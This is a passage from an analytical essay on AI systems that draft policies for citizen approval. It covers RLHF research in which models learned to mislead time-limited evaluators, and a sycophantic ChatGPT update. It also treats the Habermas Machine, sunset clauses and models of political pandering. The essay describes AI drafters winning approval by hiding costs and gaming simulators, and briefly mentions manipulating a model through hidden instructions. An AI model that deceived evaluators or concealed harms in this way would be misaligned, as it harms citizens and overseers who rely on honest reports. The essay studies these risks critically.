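Training on real outcomes would be slow, so Liang and colleagues had a model simulate them. In the main experiment this was Llama-3.1-70B again. Utility was 0.18 with that simulator and 0.12 when they used the adviser's own, much smaller model instead, compared with −0.71 when they trained on early ratings. Even a fairly weak model worked because the simulation did not take the adviser's conversation into account, so the adviser could not improve the simulated outcome by praising a television.

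A policy drafter would have more room to exploit a simulator's mistakes than the shopping adviser has, because it changes the policy itself. The adviser can change only its words, and the simulator can look up the televisions' features. If the simulator wrongly predicts that old water mains will last another forty years, a drafter that searches thousands of drafts will tend to pick one that neglects them. A drafter with its own aim would also have a reason to bias the forecast if it ran the simulation. A city would be safer getting the simulation from somebody else and testing it first on old policies whose results are known.

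*Augur* (2026) tested whether simulating how people would react improved models' judgements on 50 decisions about products and policies. The simulation raised GPT-5.2's score from 46 to 66 per cent but lowered Claude Opus's by 4 points. Claude Opus had reached 84 per cent from the title of the decision alone. Simulation may therefore help most where a model has the least prior knowledge. But predicting how the public will react to a lower water bill is a different task from predicting when a pipe will burst.

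### Answers that readers had no time to check

Some drafts take longer to check than voters have, even when the relevant documents are available. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by giving people limited time to judge models' work. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the passage, a model's answer and its argument for that answer. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups judged work by models from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements.

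The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using a general reward based on people's votes on chatbot answers and the other using a specific reward based on earlier human judgements of arguments about such passages. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing two very simple tests, similar to those people tend to write.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
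|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which treats the experiment as a real-world example of RLHF going wrong, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. With the specific reward, readers were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers took slightly longer after it, so neither group put in less effort.

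Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model was never given the passage. Since the model being trained often couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, training could reward little except a plausible argument.

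Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward. When they used a newer model, gave both models the full passage and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but withheld the text as before, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or the other two training setups. The programming task was less severely affected, since the code had cut short about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions.

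The original researchers replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that cutting long texts is common in training. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real people can't check every answer against a long document. The critics accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people, and that this has happened in products. They object that this experiment provides little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary RLHF.

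The criticism seems right about ordinary RLHF, because a developer would normally want the model to read the text it answers questions about. A policy vote is different, since the drafter has read everything and most voters have read very little. Chandna and colleagues didn't test a model that had read everything with raters who had read very little. But the shopping adviser and the Old Bailey prosecutor both had information their raters lacked, and both became less truthful with training.

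### Expiry dates and reviews

Legislators can arrange to judge a law in hindsight by adding a sunset clause, which ends the law on a fixed date unless they renew it. In US states the interval is typically four to twelve years, according to *Sunset Legislation in the States*, and legislative staff or state auditors usually do a review first. A presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give new energy regulations an expiry date within five years. Agencies can extend a regulation by up to five years at a time, as often as they think appropriate, after taking public comments on its costs and benefits, according to Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025).

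Texas has used such reviews for decades. Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) credits them with saving $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on the reviews. These budget savings may or may not have benefited citizens, since a city could also report savings if it postponed replacing its water mains.

The wider record in US states is mixed. In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, the economist Ryan Quandt describes his study with Tanner Jones of about 60 years of state data. On average, real output per person rose by about 27 per cent within ten years of a state adopting a sunset law. It is hard to believe that reviewing agencies had so large an effect, and the estimate shrinks considerably when the comparison excludes poorly matched states. The gains also taper off after about five years. Quandt suggests that the first reviews remove agencies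 of little value, and that the remaining agencies then learn how to survive a review. An AI drafter that learned from renewal decisions could probably do the same.

Governments used sunset clauses widely during the Covid pandemic, but the clauses often fail to stop emergency laws from continuing, according to *Approach with Caution* (Westminster Foundation for Democracy, 2022). The foundation considers review central to whether they work, and warns that without an effective review, a sunset clause can help make emergency powers normal. Citizen review could have a similar problem, because people may approve a doubtful law more readily if they expect it to end. Legislators may then extend it, as Congress did with many of the 2017 tax cuts.

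Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that expiry dates should be the rule in certain policy areas. But Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, who studied temporary laws in practice, notes that few empirical studies of them exist.

### A 15-year cost under a 5-year review

Suppose voters approve a law that cuts each household's water bill by 60 euros a year and comes up for renewal every five years. The city pays for the cut by replacing fewer mains. Each year of neglect adds 100 euros per household to a repair bill that is not due until year 15.

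| Year of review | Saved on bills so far | Repairs paid so far | Repair cost built up | Result so far | Result including built-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | €300 | €0 | €500 | +€300 | −€200 |
| 10 | €600 | €0 | €1,000 | +€600 | −€400 |
| 15 | €900 | €1,500 | €1,500 | −€600 | −€600 |

If reviewers count only what has happened so far, they will renew the law twice, and the second time they will have ten years of good results to cite. Each renewal costs a household another 200 euros. The review may even do harm, because accurate figures make a bad law look proven. A single review in year 15 would detect the cost, but only after it had reached its full size.

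Reviewers could do better by having engineers inspect the mains in year 5 and estimate the 500 euros of repairs that have built up. This is still a forecast, but an easier one than voters faced at the start, because the engineers can examine five years of wear. It works only if somebody knows that the mains need inspecting. If the drafter chooses what to inspect, it can leave out the mains, so an independent auditor or the law's opponents should choose instead.

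### Rewarding a drafter for results

Suppose the city rewards its drafter for measured results instead of votes. For the law on water bills, the drafter gets 300 points in year 5, another 300 in year 10 and −1,200 in year 15. The total is right, but developers would probably have retrained or replaced the drafter several times before the last score came in. If the city held back all reward until year 15, the drafter would learn nothing from the law before then. The city could instead use the engineers' estimate to give the drafter −200 points in year 5.

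Measured results also need a comparison group. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being had improved no more than the control group's. Without that group, the researchers could not have separated the effect of the advice from that of a friendly chat.

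A law's effects might be judged by comparing districts that have adopted it with similar districts that adopt it later. The comparison is easier with simulated businesses. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) returns a business to the same morning and compares four continuations that face the same chance events. A city can't be rerun, so if a few mild winters spare neglected pipes, the drafter could be rewarded for neglecting them. Averaging results over many laws would reduce this problem.

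The city could also score the drafter's forecasts. In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, routinely compare the costs and benefits of major regulations after the fact, starting with a pilot study. Manns hopes this will temper optimistic assumptions. A penalty for overly optimistic forecasts would discourage the drafter from leaving out a foreseeable expense, even if the law turned out well overall.

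Asking citizens to rate each law again after some years would be cheaper. This would work for problems everyone notices, such as burst pipes, but a drafter rewarded for later ratings could still neglect levees, since American voters did not reward disaster preparedness.

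## The Habermas Machine, an AI that drafts statements for group approval

The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, writes short statements of opinion and picks the one it predicts a group will approve. It is the closest thing yet to an AI that drafts laws for citizens' approval. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that agreement emerges when rational people debate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on political questions in experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

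### From five opinions to one statement

A group of about five people receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write a private paragraph about it. A language model, trained on statements that earlier groups rated highly, then writes 16 candidate statements. A smaller reward model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the 16. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner.

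The voting rule matters because many of the candidate statements are nearly alike. Suppose three people want higher water bills to pay for new mains and two want low bills. If three statements support higher bills and one supports low bills, counting only first choices could give each of the three statements one vote and the low-bills statement two, so low bills would win. The Schulze method compares statements in pairs, and each statement for higher bills would beat the one for low bills by three to two.

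The system repeats this process to produce several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule selects one. Each person then writes a private critique of it, the system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the group ranks those. Each question takes about 15 minutes. The participants know that an algorithm writes the statements, and they never talk to each other.

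When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, the simulated election turned out to contribute most to the high endorsement, according to a follow-up by much of the same team, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

### Results with UK participants

In 75 groups, a sixth person acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The human mediators weren't professionals, and their statements were shorter, averaging 105 words against the machine's 126. But participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length.

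Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first versions in about two thirds of cases. They might have preferred them only because they had worked on them, so the researchers showed other groups some revised statements that ignored their critiques. These groups ranked the revised statements that used their critiques higher.

Tessler and colleagues measured disagreement by subtracting the share of a group on one side of an issue from the share on the other, so a wider gap meant less disagreement. The gap grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves it by 40 points, so the average increase equals roughly one such change in every five groups. In one set of groups, unanimous agreement rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. People who only read each other's opinions did not move closer together. However, groups also seemed to converge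 when the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may be due to mediation in general.

The researchers also estimated how much weight each statement gave to minority opinions, by converting the texts into numbers and placing them on a line between "yes" and "no". Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The participants themselves moved more towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the rounds that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

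In April and May 2023, 200 people who matched the UK population by age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics took part in a virtual citizens' assembly of three one-hour sessions. They met in groups, which all discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert testimony, which takes up much of the week in Oregon's citizen panels.

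### The proxy and the three routes

The machine maximizes group members' predicted endorsement of a statement. This prediction is a proxy for their actual rankings, which express how much they agree with each statement. The reward model also learned to predict ratings of a statement's quality, but those ratings were still participants' opinions of a text. The system doesn't measure whether acting on a statement would do good. If a government followed the assembly's advice and sent fewer people to prison, the statement's score would be the same whether crime rose or fell.

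The machine therefore optimizes for approval, though fairly lightly. In the numerical model, the best of 16 drafts would have an approval of about 2.5, compared with 3.55 for the best of 100. Training on highly rated statements adds some further optimization pressure.

The Habermas Machine could use persuasive framing to win approval. *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the “Habermas machine”* (2024) quotes Tessler as saying that the model was "not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator". That was the aim, but a search for high endorsement rewards attractive wording as readily as a real compromise. Training models to win votes created a similar incentive, though those models served one candidate against another.

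Tessler and colleagues tested for some kinds of undue influence. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority view were no more likely to move towards it, and in the assembly, a slant towards "yes" in the statements did not predict a shift towards "yes". Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and more logical than the human mediators', and about equally fair as summaries of the group's opinions. The researchers did not report testing whether the statements were factually accurate, or whether some won support by leaving out a hard choice.

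The Habermas Machine couldn't win approval by postponing costs, because its statements never took effect. It also had little room to win approval through provisions that voters can't evaluate, because each statement was a short paragraph built from the group's own opinions, with no legal text or budget behind it, and everyone could read all of it. The policy's effects were still hidden, since someone can endorse easier asylum rules without knowing what they would lead to. A version that drafted actual laws would be able to win approval in both ways.

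### Facts and vague wording

The machine doesn't check facts, so if participants are badly informed, its statement may repeat their errors. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for finding common ground among people who are already informed. Tessler and colleagues accept this limit, but answer that citizens' assemblies also rest on the idea that free and fair debate can produce legitimate agreement, and that other parts of the process, such as expert testimony, should supply the facts. In their follow-up, they suggest an AI assistant that would answer participants' questions from balanced material that people had vetted beforehand.

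This division of labour is reasonable for a mediator. It would work less well for a drafter of laws, because the most important facts would be about the draft itself, and citizens couldn't include them in opinions they wrote before seeing it.

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) raise the objection most relevant to approval as a measure. They point out that approval can't show whether a statement makes a substantive advance, since the statement may be just vague enough to hide a disagreement. A group divided over water bills might unanimously endorse "fair bills and responsible investment in our pipes", and the city still wouldn't know whether to raise the bill. Lazar and Manuali also suspect that participants compromised easily because little was at stake and the experiment encouraged open-mindedness.

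In reply, Tessler and colleagues say the statements in small groups were informative, but concede that optimizing for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland ones. They propose working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage. But each stage would select for endorsement, so specific proposals might gradually disappear. The team says this approach still needs testing in real settings.

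They also stress that common ground need not mean agreement on a policy. A statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. This is a good answer to the charge that the machine forces a consensus, but it makes endorsement harder to interpret, because a high score could mean that people support a policy or only accept a description of their dispute.

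Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that the participants' rankings don't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the machine produced a wording that everyone could accept. He proposes adding a measure from political science, the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate considerations about an issue and rank policies, both before and after deliberation. The index is high when pairs of participants agree about the policies as much as they agree about the considerations.

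For two people, the index is 1 minus twice the gap between the correlation of their ratings of the considerations and the correlation of their policy rankings. If their ratings correlate at 0.8 and their rankings at 0.7, the pair scores 0.8. If their rankings correlate at only 0.1, the pair scores −0.4. A group's index is the average over all pairs, and in twelve human citizens' assemblies it rose by about 0.1 during deliberation. A vague statement that everyone endorsed would not raise the index by itself. The index would improve the measurement of deliberation, but it would not measure public benefit because it requires no judgement about which conclusions are good.

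### What people lose by not meeting

Participants in these experiments wrote to a machine and read what it wrote back. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe uses Habermas's own theory to criticize this design. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not want people to steer their discussions towards consensus, so a system that optimizes for consensus may conflict with the kind of discussion he valued. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

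Tessler and colleagues agree that people who never meet may not build trust or empathy. But writing in private frees them from social pressure, and most participants felt they had influenced the result. The researchers consider it an open empirical question whether a policy needs personal trust among citizens to last.

The DeepMind team and its critics draw opposite lessons from the long public argument over how to allocate donated kidneys in the US. The team considers the new rules a success whose only serious limitation was that they took 20 years. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Han, who count about ten years, argue that the length of the process helped make the compromise possible. Doctors, patients and donor families had conflicting interests and had to keep dealing with each other, which gave them some sense of common purpose. Farrell and Han call the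 Habermas Machine "something genuinely new in the world", but object that research of this kind tends to leave out power and lasting political groups.

The kidney case suggests a more practical loss for citizen review. People who argue about a proposal for years have time to find out what it would do to them, but they probably won't discover its hidden effects in a 15-minute round.

### Doubts about formal decisions

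Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should be kept out of formal democratic decisions, though they could strengthen informal public debate. The losers of a majority vote have a reason to accept it because anyone can recount it, but nobody can retrace how a language model turned many opinions into one statement. If the decision mattered, people would also have an incentive to manipulate the model, for instance by hiding instructions for it in their submissions.

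The objection applies to only part of the Habermas Machine. Anyone with the rankings can repeat the Schulze count, and the participants' own rankings decide among the statements they see. The opaque steps are writing the candidate statements and predicting the rankings that determine which ones reach the group. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the predicted rankings so they can correct mistakes. They also say the system is not meant to produce binding policies by itself, and that people must remain free to reject its proposals.

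Citizen review gives people the same freedom, but they can't use it to recover a better draft that the system never showed them.

The follow-up leaves open several questions about real politics. Participants might misstate their opinions to sway the result, and the team doesn't know whether people would take part in good faith when the stakes are real.

### Successors and public use

Michiel Bakker, one of the machine's two lead authors, also worked on a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that interviews its user, writes an opinion on the user's behalf, can propose a group statement, and ranks the statements of others. The platform again uses the Schulze method to choose the winning statement.

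The team used ten real deliberations to compare this procedure with nine other ways of producing a statement. Two language models judged whether each agent's user would prefer the resulting statement to a plain summary by a single model. They also rated how actionable the statement was, from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

| Method | Preferred to the plain summary (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
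|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes a plain summary | 50% / 50% (by definition) | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model writes, with a prompt to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't easily be both representative and actionable, because naming an actor, a mechanism or a deadline means taking a position that some people reject. This supports the worry about vague wording, since the method that represented people best produced statements that gave a direction but few specifics. The size of the trade-off is very uncertain, though. Specific wording greatly reduced support according to the GPT judge, but by only six percentage points according to the Claude judge, and no human users took part in the comparison.

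The platform also shows that a right to correct the machine can be weak in practice. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. In one deliberation, agents wrote 54 opinions without consulting their users, and 36 of these began with the same four words, so many users may have had something to correct.

Some projects come closer to drafting policy. In a 2023 project that Lazar and Manuali describe, a language model turned the points participants disagreed on least into policy proposals. The organisers scored each proposal by how closely it matched those points and chose some for experts to refine. The public then discussed and voted on the refined proposals. The score measured only how closely a proposal matched participants' opinions, so the experts could catch problems it missed.

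*Agora* (2026) presents a tool for teaching people to find consensus. Users edit a policy proposal and see how its predicted support in a population changes, based on interviews with real people. A student who tries a few edits learns something about other people's reasons, but a program that made edits automatically and kept whatever raised support would be drafting policy to win approval. Most of the parts for such a program already exist. Political groups are also using AI to draft ballot initiatives and persuade voters, according to *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026).

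Governments have mostly used AI to summarise what people tell them. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, cites Engaged California, a state programme that first dealt with rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, and Fort Collins, Colorado, which used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. Summaries can make people sound more united than they are, and Weinberg notes that such tools have no established international standard. He wants independent tests of whether they preserve minority views as well as human summarisers do. Such tests would improve the record of what citizens want, but they wouldn't show whether the resulting policies work.

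Nobody seems to have measured the results of putting a statement from the Habermas Machine or its successors into practice. Tessler and colleagues name school boards and neighbourhood associations among the most practical early users. These bodies make many small decisions whose effects appear within a year or two, so researchers could assign some decisions to the machine and others to a human mediator, then compare the outcomes as well as what people endorsed.

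## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In every case so far, people or simulated people approved a text without knowing something important about it.

| Case | Who judged | What they could see | What they missed | What exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss company tax, 2008 | 1.86 million voters | A booklet with precise figures | The cost of the main provision | The government's estimate in 2011 |
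| US disaster budgets | Voters in presidential elections | Relief payments | Damage that levees prevented | Researchers who compared spending, votes and later damage |
| Oregon's Measure 73 | Voters in 2010 | A title and a pamphlet | Unintended effects of fixed sentences | A citizen panel, before the vote |
| Old Bailey prosecutor | Simulated jurors | The prosecutor's arguments | Which evidence was invented | The case record |
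| ChatGPT update, 2025 | Users | One answer at a time | How readily the model praised anything | Complaints after the launch |
| Shopping adviser | Simulated and human customers | The adviser's claims | Whether the product had the feature | The purchase |
| Habermas Machine | Groups of about five | A short statement | What the policy would do | Nothing so far |

People could not detect the gap from the approval figures alone in any of the cases. They had to compare the text with a record, see a result, or, in Oregon, study the measure for a week. Shoppers learned the truth within minutes, while Swiss voters learned it after three years.

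The table can't show how often approval misleads, because courts and researchers tend to study votes and models that already look suspicious. A drafter that hid a policy's drawbacks well enough to avoid suspicion would not appear in it.

### Votes compared with ratings

Sycophancy develops in models that learn from ratings, and votes differ from ratings most obviously in number. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users who can rate its answers, while a city might hold ten votes a year. Suppose a flattering title adds two points to the yes vote, but results vary by about ten points for other reasons, such as the subject or the campaign. The drafter would need roughly 200 votes with a flattering title and 200 without one to distinguish the effect from chance, which would take forty years at ten votes a year.

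This makes policy drafting safer, but only while the drafter learns solely from real votes. With a simulated electorate, the drafter can test the same draft under both titles in seconds, holding everything else constant. The drafter then gets as much feedback as a chatbot does, but with an extra source of error, because the simulated vote is a proxy for the real one. Some of those errors would hurt the drafter, since a draft that relies on fooling only simulated voters loses the referendum, which leaves the tricks that work on both simulated and real voters.

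A referendum also has a pass mark, whereas a reward model gives every answer a graded score. If the drafter's forecasts of the yes vote have a typical error of three points, a draft forecast at 50 per cent passes half the time and one at 56 per cent passes about 98 per cent of the time, so raising the forecast from 56 to 70 per cent adds almost nothing to the chance of passing. In the numerical model, stopping early protects citizens when hidden harm outweighs visible merit, because a longer search then does more damage. When hidden effects are independent of merit, stopping early misses good drafts and leaves a drafter that has its own aim with spare support it can give up to pursue that aim.

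If most drafts pass during training, a reward for passing gives the drafter little to learn from, so developers would probably reward a graded score instead, the share of yes votes.

Voters also judge as a group, and a group can be right more often than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes the classic argument for this, Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is even more likely to be right, and its chances improve as the group grows. With 101 such voters, each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

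But the theorem also implies that when each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If a misleading summary lowers each voter's accuracy to 45 per cent, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 is almost always wrong. A lone rater would still be right 45 per cent of the time, so majority voting magnifies the drafter's effect on the typical voter.

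Parties, the press and courts can keep the typical voter's chance of judging a measure correctly above 50 per cent. A person alone with a chatbot has no such help, so a controversial measure is considerably safer than a chatbot's answer. On a dull clause that nobody has studied, having more voters may make a wrong result more likely.

Unlike paid raters, who never have to live with the answers they rate, voters have to live with the law. This ought to make them more careful, but each voter has little reason to study the draft because one vote has only a tiny chance of changing the result. Someone buying a television, by contrast, gets the full benefit of checking the adviser's claims. The law also binds people who voted no, whereas a user who distrusts a chatbot can ignore it. Having to live with the law makes the policy case safer only if voters see its effects in time to act on them.

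### When politicians pander

Research on pandering deals with this question of timing. A politician panders by choosing the policy that voters believe is best for them while knowing that another would be better. Snyder (2011) traces this definition to a 2001 paper by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, which discusses Earl Warren, the governor of California. In 1950 Warren denounced a plan to make University of California staff swear loyalty oaths. Seven months later, facing a difficult re-election and a public frightened of Communism, he proposed an oath for all state employees. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the oath was against the spirit of the First Amendment and unlikely to work.

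In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole model when officials choose policy to win approval. An official chooses between a popular policy and an unpopular one, and knows which is better for the voters. The voters know only that the popular policy is more likely to be the better one, and they don't know whether the official shares their interests. At the next election they can keep the official or try someone new.

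Suppose the popular policy is right 60 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of officials share the voters' interests. If every official followed their own preferences, one who made the popular choice would have an 86 per cent chance of sharing the voters' interests, and one who made the unpopular choice would have a 73 per cent chance. A newcomer would have an 80 per cent chance, so rational voters would replace everyone who made the unpopular choice, including many officials who were right. Officials who care more about keeping office than about the policy therefore always make the popular choice.

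In this example, elected officials who always pander get an average of 1.4 out of two decisions right, one made before the election and one after it. Voters would get 1.2 right by deciding for themselves, and officials they couldn't remove would get 1.6 right. Electing officials who always pander is never the best arrangement in this model. Voters do better deciding directly if they are more likely to be right than an official is to share their interests, and better with officials they can't remove if the reverse is true.

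The result can change if voters have a chance of learning before the election whether the policy was right. Let q be the probability that they learn this, and δ the value of staying in office relative to the value of getting one's way on the policy. Pandering every time is a stable pattern if

δ(1 − 2q) > 1

If δq > 1, there is also a stable pattern in which every official chooses the right policy, even those who prefer the wrong one, because voters might find out. With δ = 3, the threshold for q is one in three under both conditions.

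Citizen review does badly by this standard. People vote on a draft before it takes effect, so q is zero for that vote. Results can influence only later votes, and only if citizens connect them with the drafter. In the water mains case, q would stay close to zero for six years. For a drafter that cares only about approval, δ is effectively infinite, and constant pandering remains possible until q reaches one half.

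Unlike a panderer, who by definition knows better than the voters, a drafter trained on approval may not. The training may even discourage it from finding out what its policies would do. Maskin and Tirole find that officials who face re-election have less reason to pay for research into which policy is better, and more reason to pay for polls. An approval-seeking drafter would likewise have more reason to use its computing time to predict how voters will react than to predict what its policies would do.

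Independent evaluators can raise q by publishing their judgement of how policies have turned out. Maskin and Tirole tentatively suggest that evaluators should not face election themselves, since they might then pander too. Publicity has a similar value in their *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, where officials spend money on interest groups to show that they share the groups' concerns. This spending widens the deficit when voters can't see its effect on the deficit. If voters can see the effect but don't know how inclined the official is to spend, the prospect of re-election may instead encourage restraint.

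Scott Ashworth and Shotts, whose work Snyder also describes, found that a watchful press usually helps in the same way, but that a press that sometimes makes mistakes can increase pandering. In their model, voters keep a politician who made the popular choice unless commentators show that it was wrong, and keep one who made the unpopular choice only if commentators show that it was right. A politician with a sound but unpopular plan may therefore drop it for fear of mistaken criticism. For the same reason, an AI drafter that learned from press coverage could avoid useful reforms that are hard to explain.

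### How much politicians pander in practice

Canes-Wrone and Shotts looked for pandering in 235 US budget issues between 1972 and 1999 by comparing presidents' positions with opinion polls. As Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics* reports, presidents followed public opinion more closely when an election was near, especially if their popularity was about average. Very popular presidents could risk an unpopular position, and unpopular ones needed a policy success more than another popular promise. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if approval worked as a pass mark. But a president who follows opinion may simply agree with it, and the polls can't show which presidents acted against their own judgment.

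Judges provide a clearer test because the facts of a case don't depend on the election calendar. *Accountability and Coercion* (2004) examined 22,095 criminal cases in Pennsylvania in the 1990s and found that elected judges gave harsher sentences as their next election approached. It attributes at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, or about 30 to 45 days per case. The study's explanation is that voters notice overly light sentences more easily than overly heavy ones. The pattern may not be universal, since the earlier evidence for it came from only three states, as Dippel and Poyker (2019) point out in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*

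Maskin and Tirole cite another finding that resembles the water example. Households pay less for electricity in US states where voters elect the utility regulators than in states that appoint them. The price alone can't show whether elected regulators are better at resisting companies that overcharge or are letting the grid decay.

A laboratory experiment allows a more direct test, because the experimenter knows which policy is right. In Woon's *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice* (2014), 110 people, mostly students, took turns as voters and politicians in a version of Maskin and Tirole's game, with the same 60 and 80 per cent figures as above. Voters re-elected 87 per cent of politicians who made the popular choice and 55 per cent of those who made the unpopular one. Yet politicians who shared the voters' interests chose the popular policy only 19 per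 cent of the time when they knew it was wrong.

In some sessions these politicians gave up money by refusing to pander. Re-election in those sessions was worth 175 points and the politician's preferred policy 25. Given how voters behaved, pandering earned about 150 points on average and choosing the right policy about 123. The politicians may have held back out of decency, or because they hadn't worked out the odds. Training on reward would tend to remove either kind of restraint from an AI drafter, because it reinforces whatever gets more reward. The experiment is therefore less reassuring about AI drafters than about human politicians.

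Woon also let participants choose among the three arrangements, offering a large bonus based on how well they then did as voters. About half chose politicians they could not remove, the arrangement with the highest expected payoff. Many others preferred to keep elections or to decide directly, although deciding directly had the lowest expected payoff. They may have misjudged the odds, or preferred the elections they had just practised. But Woon also mentions a desire for control, and someone who wants control for its own sake is not making a mistake by accepting a lower expected payoff.

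### Citizens as editors

The main objection to treating citizen review as a case of Goodhart's law is that, if people are entitled to decide, their approval is more than a measure of a policy's quality. A vote for a bad law may still give the government the right to enforce it.

The objection is strongest on a purely procedural view of democracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, pure proceduralists hold that a decision is legitimate if it comes from a fair democratic process, whatever its results. They argue that people disagree too deeply about good results to share a standard for judging them. The philosopher David Estlund replies that flipping a coin is fair too. Proceduralists can answer that a vote treats people as equals in a way a coin flip does not, by giving each of them a say.

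On the proceduralist view, a city that openly explained the neglect of its water mains and won the vote would have acted legitimately. But proceduralists also need the process to be fair, and voters are hardly on equal terms with a drafter that has tested thousands of wordings to find the one that best hides a drawback.

Philip Pettit treats approval as an important part of democracy but not the whole of it. His *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2004) in effect gives citizens two roles, as authors and as editors. As authors, they use elections to make government take up policies that serve their common interests, and as editors they challenge policies that pass as public ones but serve a faction. Government should track the interests that citizens share and are ready to acknowledge, and citizens' power to challenge it helps keep it doing so.

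In *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) judges whether citizens have enough control by how the losers can regard a decision. They should have reason to think it was just tough luck, and no reason to see a hostile or indifferent will behind it. A resident who voted for new mains and lost after an honest debate can think this, but not one who receives a 900-euro repair bill because the drafter chose the wording that best concealed it.

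Citizens acting as editors of policy need to be able to check a draft's claims, as well as accept or reject the finished text. Pettit's citizens can protest, go to court and form associations, and they rely on independent auditors and statisticians. He would have these officials appointed under transparent procedures, because having to win elections could give them motives that conflict with their duties.

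AI companies have used polls of users and users' preferences between chatbot answers as proxies for public opinion. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, apply Pettit's ideas to these companies and point out that a majority's choice can differ from the public interest even when everyone shares the interest at stake. Everyone wants freedom from harassment, for example, but a majority may overlook a threat of harassment that mainly affects a small group. Cohen and Suzor argue that people need to be able to organise and to get information from independent sources, and that power needs to be divided among several bodies.

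These safeguards would make it harder to hide costs, but a developer could turn them into another target. If the drafter lost reward whenever citizens challenged a law, it would learn to write laws that nobody challenges. Some of those would be good laws, and others would harm people who can't easily organise.

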